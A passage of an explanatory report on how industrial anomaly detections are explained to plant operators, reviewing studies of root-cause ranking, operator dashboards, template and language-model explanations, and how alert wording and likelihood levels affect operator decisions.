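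In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that a statistical method that scored every sensor mis-ranked the true cause 79% to 100% of the time on industrial benchmarks. A shortlist of the 15 signals with the largest deviations contained the cause in only 35% to 64% of cases. On cloud software benchmarks, the shortlist contained the cause in 98% to 100% of cases, but the test faults there, such as an overloaded processor, push the faulty component's own signal far above normal. A vendor's accuracy figures from cloud software are therefore weak evidence of how well its method works on industrial equipment such as pumps.

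The researchers, some of whom work for the energy technology company Baker Hughes, then expanded the shortlist to include signals that had moved early or switched state, which raised its coverage to between 63% and 67%. They also had a language model reorder the shortlist. When the shortlist was certain to include the cause, giving the model a short document describing the plant let it beat the best other method by 7 to 18 percentage points. The document probably helped because it showed connections that the size of a deviation doesn't, such as which valve feeds which pump. Reordering can't help when the cause is missing from the shortlist, as it was about a third of the time.

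A related signal can also rank above the one that experts associate with the fault. In the simulated chemical plant that Zaccaria and colleagues used, the fault was in the temperature of the cooling water entering a condenser, which experts associate with the separator temperature. Across the anomalies, however, reactor pressure ranked as more important. The two signals are closely linked in the process, so an operator who started with reactor pressure would at least have been looking in the right area.

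*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) instead looks for disturbed relationships between sensors. This suits the original pump example, where low flow combined with high current reveals the problem. The method would direct attention to the pump that links the two readings. So far, however, it assumes that the sensors themselves work.

Operators often want to know first whether the sensor works. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) proves that some process changes and instrument faults look identical on a single channel. On artificial data, its method identified the correct cause for 91% of detected events using one channel and 99% using two. On recorded signals with artificial faults, the figure was 84.5%, but the method also raised 34 false alarms an hour on a recording with no anomalies.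 Where a plant already has a second signal, it is an easy source of extra evidence, but the detector must still raise few enough false alarms to be usable.

### The Boxberg dashboard

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how operators interpret such evidence. The team built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt coal unit at Boxberg in eastern Germany, one of Europe's largest power plants. Four or five operators monitor the unit around the clock. The developers, mainly from ABB and the plant's operating company, LEAG, had ten years of archived data, over three terabytes, and used an autoencoder to detect anomalies.

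An operator first picks a part of the plant, such as a coal mill, and sees a bar chart of its anomaly scores over time. Selecting an anomaly brings up all four kinds of evidence:

- A ring chart shows each signal's contribution, which the software calculates from its reconstruction errors over the period of the anomaly.
- A trend chart draws the actual signal in blue and the rebuilt one, as an approximation of normal, in red.
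- Similar past anomalies turn green in the bar chart. A clustering program finds them by treating the errors of all the signals as a fingerprint.
- A list gives the number and the text of the alarms that occurred during the anomaly.

In September 2023, the developers presented the dashboard to operators at a training centre and interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. Some worked in the control room, while others went out to inspect equipment. They rated each element of the dashboard from 0, "not helpful at all", to 4, "absolutely helpful".

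Signal contributions were the highest-rated explanation, with the top mark from all five operators. The operators said the chart would help them decide where to send a colleague. Most also gave the trend chart the top mark, because finding a sensor's configured limits in their existing system took many manual steps. The developers had doubted the value of the alarm list, since the control system already displays every alarm, but the operators liked not having to search for the relevant ones. They found past cases useful mainly when somebody had investigated the earlier event.

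These ratings are encouraging about what operators want but weak evidence of what works. Five people judged a demonstration on archived data, in conversation with its developers, and nobody measured whether they found faults faster or more accurately. The chart they liked best can also point to the wrong machine, because it relies on raw reconstruction error. In Fung and colleagues' tests, that method ranked the manipulated signal first in at most 39% of attacks. However, those tests involved cyberattacks, not worn coal mills, and a field operator sent to the second-best sensor may well come across the fault on the way.

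The operators asked for plain sensor names, because younger field operators couldn't readily decode tags in the power industry's naming standard, and for a short paragraph summarising the numerical evidence. The developers added both after the interviews, so no operator rated the text. The paragraph follows a fixed template in which a score above the 75th percentile becomes "very high", although a quarter of scores lie above that level by definition.

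All five agreed that the AI may alert them but must never intervene by itself. They wanted to judge whether an anomaly was real before anybody acted, and they needed an explanation to do that. One field operator pointed out that a person standing next to an engine may hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room can hear.

The interviewees worried most about the feedback buttons, which let an operator confirm an anomaly or object to it. The developers planned to retrain the detector on these answers. The interviewees expected some colleagues to be "chronic dissenters" who always click "object". The detector would then learn to treat real faults as normal and stop showing them to anyone on the crew. One remedy would be to have a second person check objections before they are used for training. The interviewees liked being able to write a note on an anomaly, which reminded them of their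 shift book, but they expected colleagues to leave contradictory notes.

### What other operators needed

Signal contributions worked less well elsewhere. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a dashboard on site with eight control-room operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. The dashboard forecast a quality measure instead of detecting anomalies, and its main explanation was a grid showing how much weight the model gave each sensor. Most of the operators didn't understand the grid at first glance, but it led them to check the heavily weighted sensors first.

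Many operators with little knowledge of AI assumed that if a sensor was important to the model, it caused the outcome. At the pulp mill, operators were therefore confused about why Kappa, the quality measure, was important for forecasting Kappa. A measure's last value usually helps to predict its next one, but it makes no sense as a cause. Most participants also wrongly thought that the model adjusts the important features by itself to improve the results. A few believed that it could act directly on the process, for example by changing the dose of chemicals at the mine. An operator who believes this may wait for the system to fix the problem.

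The number of signals an alert lists also affects how useful people find it. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, mostly in security, to rate sample outputs from 1 to 5 for usefulness. A list of five signals scored 4.1 if it missed the true signal in 10% of attacks, but only 1.6 if it did so in half. A list of twenty that missed the true signal in 10% of attacks scored 3.1, and a list of all 34 signals, which could never miss it, scored 2.4. People evidently accept some errors in return for a shorter list. But the tested methods didn't reach the accuracy that participants found very useful, and at realistic accuracy participants preferred the longer lists.

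The operators in Zhang and colleagues' study already looked for causes by plotting several variables on one chart and checking for patterns they knew from experience. The dashboard made this awkward, because they had to find a sensor, memorise its value and scroll to the next one. For the cooling-water pump, a single chart of flow and current would probably fit their habits better than a ring divided into 64% and 36%.

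## How a detection is turned into a written explanation

The Boxberg operators asked for a short paragraph summarising the numbers. Software can write one in several ways, which differ mainly in how the explanation gets the cause of the anomaly. An engineer may have put the cause into a rule months earlier, a diagnostic program may calculate it, a search may find it in an old work order, or a language model may infer it while the operator waits.

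### SumTime-Turbine

In April 2000, researchers at the University of Aberdeen began SumTime, a project on computer-written summaries of measurements over time. Its first subjects were weather forecasts and gas turbines. *A Two-stage Model for Content Determination* (Sripada, Reiter and colleagues) reports that a forecast typically drew on tens of values for tens of parameters, while a turbine summary might have to cover tens of thousands of values for hundreds of parameters.

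Nobody was writing summaries of turbine data at the time, so the team had no examples to imitate. Instead, they asked turbine experts to talk through the data. The experts interpreted each signal in the context of the others. For instance, a rise in output voltage might simply be the result of an increase in fuel. They also described trends as physical events, such as a shaft "running down" when its speed reading fell.

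The team then built a prototype intended for experts who had to understand archived data sets too large to show in one graph (Yu, Reiter and colleagues, *SumTime-Turbine*, 2003). *Choosing the content of textual summaries of large time-series data sets* (Yu, Reiter and colleagues, 2007) describes how the prototype reduced 100 kilobytes or more of readings to a few sentences.

*Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems* (Gkatzia, 2016) describes software that matches stretches of data to known shapes, translates the shapes into more abstract concepts, and then picks the patterns worth reporting. For the cooling-water pump, it might find a drop in flow and a rise in current, combine them into "delivering less water for more effort", and keep that pattern because it is rare. It would leave out a dip in flow that happens at every shift change. The text gives background information first, then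 an overall description, then the most significant patterns, an order based on how experts summarise sensor data.

SumTime-Turbine selected patterns partly by how often they had occurred before. Rarity is a sensible basis for choosing what to describe, but this method could treat a fault that recurs every week as ordinary.

Sripada and colleagues thought most users would rather have the right content in clumsy wording than the wrong content in good wording. This is a useful warning about language models, because their wording is nearly always good, whether or not the content is right.

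### A template with slots

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps for the numbers. For the pump, the software receives the readings, the detector's rebuilt values, the score and the threshold. It calculates the differences, sorts them by size and fills in the gaps:

> The cooling-water pump's flow is 190 m³/h, 8% below the expected 206. Motor current is 54 A, 5% above the expected 51.6. Bearing temperature and vibration are as expected.

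This text doesn't give a cause. To add one, an engineer has to write a rule. For example, if flow is more than one usual spread too low and current is more than one usual spread too high, the software adds "Possible obstruction in the pump". The engineer therefore decides the cause in advance, much as a rationalisation team does for an ordinary alarm.

Rules always produce the same text from the same data, so a team can test every sentence before an operator sees it. Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, argues that rules are still the best way to build some text-writing systems, although neural networks have received more attention in recent years.

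But a template repeats any mistake in its input. For the healthy pump with the faulty current meter, it would print "flow is 200 m³/h, 7% below the expected 216". This explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly reports the evidence and the detector's decision, but it points to the wrong fault. The obstruction rule would also apply, because current appears 1.2 spreads too high. The software has no rule for a fault that nobody foresaw, so in that case the operator gets only the description.

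Writing the rules also takes time. The Aberdeen researchers' work led in 2009 to a company, Data2Text, which worked closely with another firm, Arria, according to the University of Aberdeen. Bloor Research, an analyst firm, estimated that Arria's rules took three to six months to configure. The finished system could add relevant past readings and recommended actions to an alert.

Shell used Arria's software to monitor rotating equipment on six oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Hart Energy's *Making Machines Articulate*, engineers had sometimes needed three hours or more to review the data and maintenance history behind a problem, while the software wrote its report in 60 to 90 seconds. The article reads like an advertisement and doesn't say how often the reports were right. The speed is still believable, because collecting records was the slow part of the engineers'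 work.

### Rewording a finished diagnosis

A language model can make a diagnosis easier to read, but something else has to produce it first, and the pump's autoencoder doesn't. Low flow with high current could mean debris in the impeller, a flow meter that reads low, or a current meter that reads high.

A diagnostic program can separate these causes by checking several physical relations at once. Suppose engineers add a pressure gauge at the pump's outlet. In a healthy pump, each pair of readings fits a known curve, so there are three checks, and each fault upsets a different set of them:

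| Fault | Current fits flow? | Pressure fits flow? | Current fits pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow meter | No | No | Yes |
| Current meter | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure gauge | Yes | No | No |
| Debris in the impeller | No | No | Usually no |

If all three checks fail, the program reports debris, and the language model turns that result into sentences:

> There is probably debris in the cooling-water pump. The flow, motor current and outlet pressure readings are all inconsistent with one another, which a single faulty sensor would not cause.

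Here the program determines the cause by applying the table that the engineers built. The diagnosis can still be wrong if the real fault is missing from the table. For instance, worn internal seals may also upset all three checks.

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system of this kind built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It combined PRO-AID, a physics-based diagnostic tool, with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. PRO-AID uses equations based on principles such as the conservation of mass and energy. The difference between the two sides of an equation, called the residual, should be close to zero when everything works. PRO-AID also stores information on which faults can disturb which residuals.

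GPT-4 received a list of the sensors, the possible faults and the equations, along with recent readings and PRO-AID's latest results. Because GPT-4 could process only about twelve pages of text at a time, a separate program selected and organised its input.

The test took place in a facility that circulates liquid sodium. Staff added 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple, TC 117, at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, once the change stood out from the noise, five residuals had moved away from zero. The only fault in PRO-AID's list that matched this pattern was a faulty TC 117. GPT-4 named it correctly and listed the five equations and their sensors. Dave and colleagues credit GPT-4 with deducing the diagnosis, but little deduction was needed because only one fault matched.

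When the researchers asked GPT-4 why it had ruled out the other faults, it answered that those faults would have disturbed a different set of residuals. This is true, but an operator could hardly check it. A flow meter, FT 103, also appears in all five equations, so the list by itself doesn't show why the fault is in the thermocouple rather than the flow meter. An equation that GPT-4 left out probably does. Three of the five are copies of a heat-transfer equation in which a calculated value replaces one of the other thermocouples. The fourth copy, whose residual stayed near zero, presumably replaces TC 117. A much better explanation would have been that the equation balances as soon as TC 117 is left out.

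GPT-4 did worse when it had no diagnosis to reword. When the researchers gave it only statistics on the readings of a healthy thermocouple, TC 119, it wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The researchers counted this answer as correct because its conclusion was correct, but an operator who read it might well send somebody to check the sensor.

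Dave and colleagues judged these outputs themselves, on a single artificial fault. No operators rated them.

### Adding manuals and past cases

A language model can also receive documents that a search has found, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The software usually converts each document into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and fetches those closest to the query. For the pump, the query might be the pattern of errors together with the pump's name, and the result might be:

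> Low flow and high motor current also occurred together last March, when a fitter removed debris from the impeller. A high-vibration alarm sounded briefly when the pump started yesterday afternoon.

The cause given in the explanation now comes from whoever wrote the old work order, provided the search found the right one. If the fitter was wrong at the time, the software will repeat the mistake, which may look more credible because the explanation cites a dated document.

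The search can also return a document that matches the search terms but not the fault. A search for "low flow" would return a pump manual's page on low flow, which is likely to mention a blocked inlet strainer. But in most centrifugal pumps, a blocked strainer lowers the current along with the flow, so it is a poor explanation for this alert.

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MindRAG, a system for analysts who monitor rotating machinery. The paper reports that fewer than 20% of the alarms from existing monitoring systems count as informative. Analysts from two large process companies in northern Sweden and an equipment supplier wanted fewer false alarms, especially from faulty cables and sensors, and better estimates of fault severity.

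When these analysts find a real fault, they attach a note to the signal or write a work order. MindRAG stores these texts with the signals and each sensor's place in the machine. The language model can call functions that search this store, so it can use a new vibration recording to find what an analyst wrote about a similar one. The old notes substitute for labelled examples of faults.

A search for similar notes can't show which sensor positions have had the most faults, because it returns only a handful of notes and the question requires a count. Reading the whole archive would be slow and expensive. The MindRAG paper instead proposes giving the model a list of the sensor positions so that it can request the number of faults at each one.

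The system is weaker at predicting timing. Löwenmark and colleagues point out that the model can't reliably predict how a fault will develop, so it bases its maintenance advice on similar past cases. They treat its predictions as indicators of severity, not as accurate estimates of remaining life. If the cooling-water pump ran for nine days after the March alert, the explanation can include that, but it shouldn't give nine days as a forecast this time.

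One experienced analyst helped to evaluate MindRAG, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The tool is meant for analysts, so an analyst was the right judge. But an analyst who can spend an afternoon investigating a bearing may value a long list of past cases more than an operator who has ten minutes.

Experts can also supply the background knowledge directly. *Toward Human-Centered Explainability* (Padín Torrente, Carneiro and Ortega-Fernández, 2026) describes this approach for cybersecurity alerts on a company network. An autoencoder flagged unusual traffic, SHAP divided the anomaly score among the traffic's features, and a language model turned the result into text using expert-validated knowledge.

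That knowledge matters because a SHAP result shows how much each measurement contributed to a detection, not what caused the fault. Given the pump's 60% for current and 40% for flow, a model could write that current contributed most, and many operators would take current for the cause, as those at the mine and the mill did with their dashboard. Expert context can add, for instance, that high current with low flow often means something is stuck in the pump.

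Padín Torrente and colleagues found that smaller language models improved significantly as they received more expert context, which narrowed the gap with larger ones. This could help plants that don't want to send data to an outside company, since a small model is easier to run on site. But the data came from network attacks, not industrial equipment, and another language model judged the explanations against a list of criteria. This method can compare many texts cheaply, but it can't show whether a security analyst, let alone a plant operator, would have made a better decision with the explanations.

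### Letting the model find the cause

In the most ambitious design, the language model receives the readings, the feature attribution and perhaps a description of the plant, and works out the cause itself:

> The most likely cause is debris in the impeller, because flow has fallen while the motor is drawing more current. If the blockage gets worse, the process may lose cooling. Start the standby pump and have someone inspect the impeller.

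This is the most useful of the four texts if it is right. The model may also recognise a fault that no rule covers and that has never happened at this plant. But no other part of the system produces a diagnosis to check the text against, so a mistake is harder to catch.

Sometimes the model's input doesn't contain enough information to identify the fault. The pump with debris and the healthy pump with the faulty current meter produced the same errors, so no model can distinguish them using only the errors or the percentages. If the model also receives the readings, its explanation can point out that the healthy pump's flow is exactly at its usual 200 and that the meter may be faulty. A plant should probably check what data its existing model receives before buying a better one.

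Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, consider it inappropriate to give a language model raw sensor data, because its output may include false information. Their system first turns the data into a description. Their digital twin is closer to a catalogue of normal behaviour, which the software learns from recorded data. Digital twins are usually detailed simulations of a plant, which are expensive to build and keep up to date.

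The catalogue depends on the positions of the valves and pumps, because a rising tank level is normal when the inlet valve is open but suspicious when it is closed. For each sensor and each combination of positions, the software cuts the normal records into windows of 30 readings. It describes each window by 13 features, such as its highest and lowest values and its slope in each third. It then groups similar windows and sets each group's normal range for a feature, leaving out only the most extreme values, for example the top and bottom 0.5%. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then writes a short description of what to expect from each sensor when a related valve or pump is in a given position.

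During operation, a new window counts as normal if it falls within, or close enough to, the ranges of any suitable group. If it clearly doesn't, the software declares an anomaly. GPT-5-mini then compares the window with the stored descriptions and names the valves or pumps whose positions match them worst, to suggest where the problem is.

In ambiguous cases, where the plant is in a combination of positions that the catalogue doesn't contain and no similar group clearly fits, the language model both decides whether there is an anomaly and writes the justification. The paper lists as a contribution that the explanations leave the detector's decisions unchanged, but this is true only in clear cases. Unfamiliar combinations are most likely during start-ups, repairs and emergencies, when the operator has the least time to question the text. The display should at least show whether the detector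 or the language model made the decision.

Woo and colleagues illustrate the system with one attack on a water treatment testbed. The attacker forced an inlet valve, MV-101, to stay open when it should have been closed, and the tank overflowed. GPT-5-mini described the tank level as abnormal, rising and unstable, and listed two possible causes, the valve MV-101 and the pump P101. The attack log lists only the valve, so the explanation is half wrong as a statement of the cause, though it is still a good short list of things to check in a plant with 51 variables.

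The authors chose this example and judged it themselves, using the attack log. The detector had also caught this attack, and operators get no explanation for an anomaly it misses. The system detected 83% of the anomalous samples on this testbed, but only 43% on a related water distribution testbed.

### What the text adds to the score

The texts above add five kinds of information to the bare 0.87. The pump's autoencoder supplies only one of them.

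| Information | Example for the pump | In the detector's output? | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with normal | Flow is 190, expected 206 | Yes | None needed |
| Cause | Debris in the impeller | No | Engineer's rule, physical model, past case or the language model's inference |
| Consequence | The process may lose cooling | No | Plant drawings, process knowledge |
| Next check | Read the outlet pressure | No | Procedures, manuals, a diagnostic program |
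| Stated uncertainty | Debris in three of the last five such alerts | No | Recorded outcomes of past alerts |

A written explanation can't always compare a reading with an expected value. Autoencoders and forecasting networks calculate one, but a detector that scores how rare a reading was in the past may not.

The consequence of losing the pump can change from night to night. It is a small problem if the standby pump is ready, but a serious one if the standby is dismantled in the workshop. The sensors on the running pump can't show whether the standby is available, so the software would need access to the maintenance records. A template with a fixed sentence about lost cooling would be correct in both cases, but it wouldn't help the operator much because it wouldn't distinguish between them.

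The most useful next check is usually one that separates the possible causes. An operator can read the outlet pressure from the control room, and it can distinguish debris from a faulty meter, whereas "Inspect the pump" would be reasonable advice for almost any alert. A diagnostic program can use the table of faults to calculate which check to recommend. A language model without such a table may suggest a good check, but it may also suggest one that would give the same result whichever cause is right.

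Uncertainty is the easiest of the five to fake, because a language model can write "probably" just because the word is common in such sentences, without having calculated anything. The anomaly score can't supply a probability either. PRO-AID can use probabilistic reasoning, and a plant with good records can count the outcomes of similar past alerts. Without a source like that, it would be more honest to list the possible causes without saying how likely they are.

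A common objection is that a written explanation only restates the number. This is true of a sentence such as "The anomaly score of 0.87 exceeds the threshold and indicates abnormal behaviour", which takes longer to read than the score and adds almost nothing. In SumTime's first year, Sripada and colleagues similarly argued that a plain description of the data might not be much more useful than a graph, and that much of a summary's value comes from content that the software has computed or inferred.

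An anomaly score such as 0.87 does not include a cause, a consequence or a next check. If the written explanation gives one, it either came from another source or the language model made it up. An engineer assessing a product can therefore check which record, if any, supplied each statement in a sample explanation, and software can do part of this checking automatically.

Most of this information would also fit in a list or a chart. Sentences are better suited to reasons and conditions, such as "a single faulty sensor would not cause this" or "ignore this alert if the crew is testing the pump at low speed", which are hard to show in a chart.

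A writer can also fit the text to the reader's decision. Sripada and colleagues watched a forecaster write "20-24" for an oil rig when the predicted wind speed was 19 knots. The rig's staff used different procedures above 20 knots, such as for docking supply boats, and the forecaster knew that the wind would often rise above its average. The change made the forecast more useful, although it no longer matched the data file. Software that adjusted the pump's readings this way would need information on which values change what the operator does, and somebody at the plant would have to approve each adjustment.

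## How much an alert should say, and likelihood in words or numbers

The designer of a written alert has to choose how much information to include and how to express likelihood. Both choices can change what the operator does, even when the facts are the same.

### From 0.87 to "very high" or "probably"

The Boxberg template replaced any score above the 75th percentile with "very high", and an engineer might describe the cooling-water pump's 0.87 the same way. The phrase still tells the operator how unusual the readings are, but it doesn't show how far the score is from the threshold, and the operator can no longer use it to rank alerts.

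The score can't by itself support a different claim, "There is probably a fault." But suppose the plant's records show that 12 of the last 40 alerts with scores near 0.87, on this and similar pumps, were real faults. The chance of a real fault is then about 30%, and the designer can put that estimate into words, numbers or both.

### What readers understand by "likely"

The best evidence on whether to express likelihood in words or numbers comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings, such as above 66% for "likely" and below 33% for "unlikely".

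Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that the public consistently read the IPCC's likelihood phrases as closer to 50% than it intended. On average, people put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%. Individual readings varied widely, partly with people's ideology and views on climate change. When the text gave a numerical range alongside each phrase, readers agreed more with each other and with the IPCC, whatever their views.

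The team then repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that half of them saw only the phrase, and half saw it with a number, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Adding the number raised agreement with the IPCC's meanings from 27% to 40%. Agreement was still low, perhaps partly because the IPCC's definitions overlap, so that a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

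Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used a scale from the American intelligence services whose probability ranges do not overlap. They showed 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability the writers might have meant. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

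| Format | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Word only | 32% |
| Word, with a link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Word, with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the table or the pop-up ever used it. An operator on a night shift is even less likely to look up what "likely" means in the alarm manual, so the number needs to be in the alert itself. The word may be unnecessary, because in a later experiment with about 1,200 North Americans, those who saw only a numerical range understood it as well as those who saw the range with a word.

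Training may not lead a crew to share one meaning for each likelihood word. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn set numbers for set phrases, but whose interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the opposite. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people and found that participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

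"A fault is unlikely" and "there is some chance of a fault" both fairly describe a 30% chance that the pump has a fault, but the first suggests leaving it alone and the second suggests checking it. If the fault could stop the cooling, a 30% chance is ample reason to take a minute to read the outlet pressure.

Numbers can look more exact than they are, which is the usual argument for using words instead. With 12 real faults in 40 alerts, for example, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. But an operator who reads "12 of the last 40" can see how few cases there are, which a vague word would hide. Wintle and colleagues also describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose staff at first resisted putting numbers beside their words, for fear of seeming too scientific, and then got used to it.

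### The pump alert in three versions

The pump alert has two quantities to express, the anomaly score and the share of similar alerts that were real.

| Version | How unusual the readings are | How often such alerts were real |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | Anomaly score 0.87 | 30% |
| Word only | Anomaly score very high | Fault unlikely |
| Both | Anomaly score high (0.87, alerts start at 0.80) | Some chance of a fault (12 of the last 40 alerts, 30%) |

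In the word-only version, "very high" and "unlikely" describe the same alert. An operator may rush to the pump after seeing only "very high", or ignore the alert after seeing only "unlikely". The combined version is longer but much harder to misread. If there is room for only one of the two quantities, the share of real faults is more useful because operators can use it directly to decide whether to investigate.

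### Likelihood alarms

An ordinary anomaly alert has one threshold, so a pump is either in alert or not. A likelihood alarm adds at least one more threshold to show how likely a fault is. For instance, the operator might see a "warning" for scores between 0.80 and 0.95 and an "alarm" above that. Alarms should have higher precision than warnings because few healthy readings score above 0.95.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such a display on people who did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. They concluded that the display can help people divide their attention between tasks and doesn't necessarily add to their mental load. But only four people took part, as Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*.

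In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, 60 participants worked at a simulated chemical plant. They earned points by working out orders for chemicals and lost points for wrong decisions about containers that an automatic check had flagged as faulty. One group saw every flag as a red alarm. The other group saw the same number of flags, split into 16 alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, which were correct less often.

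When participants had no way to check a container, the group with a single type of alarm acted on about two thirds of the flags. The group with two levels acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When other participants could inspect a container with one click, those with a single type of alarm checked 92% of the flags. Those with two levels checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms. These two groups made equally few mistakes, but the two-level group got more orders right.

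The saving could be larger in a real plant, where a check may take ten minutes rather than one click. Real faults are far rarer there than in the experiment, so even the alerts at a plant's top level may be mostly false. The plant would have to measure what share of the alerts at each level are real faults before naming the levels.

More alert levels don't always help. In a later experiment with the same simulation, 10 of the 14 people who had a four-level system ignored most of the lowest warnings, and half treated the higher warnings like alarms, so they were roughly using four levels as two. The group that missed the fewest faults had a plain alarm with a high threshold. The alarm missed more faults than the other systems, but its users acted on almost every alarm.

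The newest test is less favourable to likelihood alarms. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of baggage for weapons. For each image, an automatic aid gave either one of two messages, "danger" or "safe", or one of four, with "warning" and "possible safe" in between. When the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, performance did not differ significantly between the two versions. At 90%, students did worse with four messages than with two, and worse than the aid would have done alone.

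This is weak evidence, since there were only six students at each level of reliability, but the result has a plausible explanation. At 90% reliability, only about 16 images in 100 got one of the in-between messages, so the extra levels added little information. They may mainly have encouraged students to overrule an aid that was usually right.

Another result suggests that people make poor use of a confidence estimate however it is presented. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), people judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal expression of confidence. People performed similarly with all four formats, and well below what an ideal combination of person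 and aid would achieve.

This doesn't contradict the research on climate reports, which measured whether readers understood the writer's estimate. Bartlett and McCarley measured how well people combined an estimate with their own judgement, a harder task.

Operators' experience with a system probably affects their acceptance of its alerts more than the wording does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people's agreement with an AI depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence it stated. It also reviews work in which hedged answers reduced people's agreement with the AI without improving their accuracy. Adding "possibly" to every pump alert would therefore probably make operators dismiss real faults along with false alarms. A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on alerts that turn out to be wrong.

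### Shortening alerts to suit the listener

An alert also takes time to read or hear, and something else may go wrong in the meantime. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested an assistant that saves time by leaving out what its listener already knows.

The experiment used data from 114 of the 120 people recruited online. Each participant monitored four simulated delivery drones on a grid of 24 numbers, such as battery level and altitude, that changed every 2.25 seconds. In each of 20 scenes, three or four problems arose within about 17 seconds, and the participant had to click on the right number for each. No colour or flashing marked a problem, so participants had to notice the number themselves or understand a spoken alert. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most (75%) or few (30%) of the coming problems.

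One group had an assistant that announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. When it had used up its speaking time, it only beeped. The other group had a planner that adapted its alerts to the briefing, so "battery low" could be enough if the listener already expected trouble with drone 3's battery.

The planner builds on a model from linguistics, the Rational Speech Act framework. In a simple version, each possible message gets a value:

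value = log(chance that the listener identifies the right problem) − cost of saying it

Suppose either of two pumps could have low flow, and an alert's value is the log of the probability that the operator assigns to the correct pump after hearing it, minus 0.2 for each second of speech. "Flow low" takes 1.7 seconds and "cooling-water pump, flow low" takes 2.8, the average lengths of short and full alerts in the experiment. An operator whose briefing makes the cooling-water pump 90% likely will probably understand the short alert. Its value is log(0.9) − 0.34 = −0.45, which is higher than the full alert's log(1) − 0.56 = −0.56. Without a briefing, the two pumps are equally likely, so the short alert's value falls to log(0.5) − 0.34 = −1.03 and the full alert is better. The planner in the experiment planned a sequence of alerts rather than a single one, because a long message can delay the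 next.

| | Adapted alerts | Full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected, briefed on few | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected, briefed on most | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The gain was largest when participants had been told little. When they knew about most problems in advance, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The gain didn't come from clicking more often at random, and people with the planner found the task no more demanding.

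They also understood the shortened alerts. Their first click was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 29% for someone who used only the words of the alert. By the end of the scene, they had found the problem after 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. Short alerts took more thought. People needed 0.6 seconds longer after the voice stopped than they did with a full alert, but the short alert ended 1.1 seconds sooner.

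The experiment doesn't show that alerts should be short, because brevity may not have been the cause. The planner also announced different problems, and at different times. It spoke for about as long as the other assistant overall, giving 49 messages to the other's 40.

The full-alert assistant had always used up its time before the late problems arose, so it announced none of them. These were about one problem in twelve but account for roughly half of the planner's extra detections. An assistant that gave full alerts but skipped whatever the briefing had covered might have achieved much of the same gain. Das and colleagues didn't test one, and they say their results don't isolate the effect of shortening alerts.

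The planner also had an exact record of what each person had been told, because the researchers had written the briefings. No control room has this. Software in a plant could check whether the shift log mentions yesterday's vibration alarm, but not whether the operator has read or remembered it. Several operators may also share a screen and know different things. The participants were members of the public who had two practice rounds. Plant operators have far more background knowledge, which might make short alerts work better, but misunderstanding an alert would have far more serious consequences in a plant than it did in the study.

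Shortening probably helps written alerts less than spoken ones. An operator can skim a written alert and skip or reread details such as a pump's name, but a spoken alert has to finish before the next can start. For text on a screen, the order of the information may matter more than the total length.

### Acting now and understanding later

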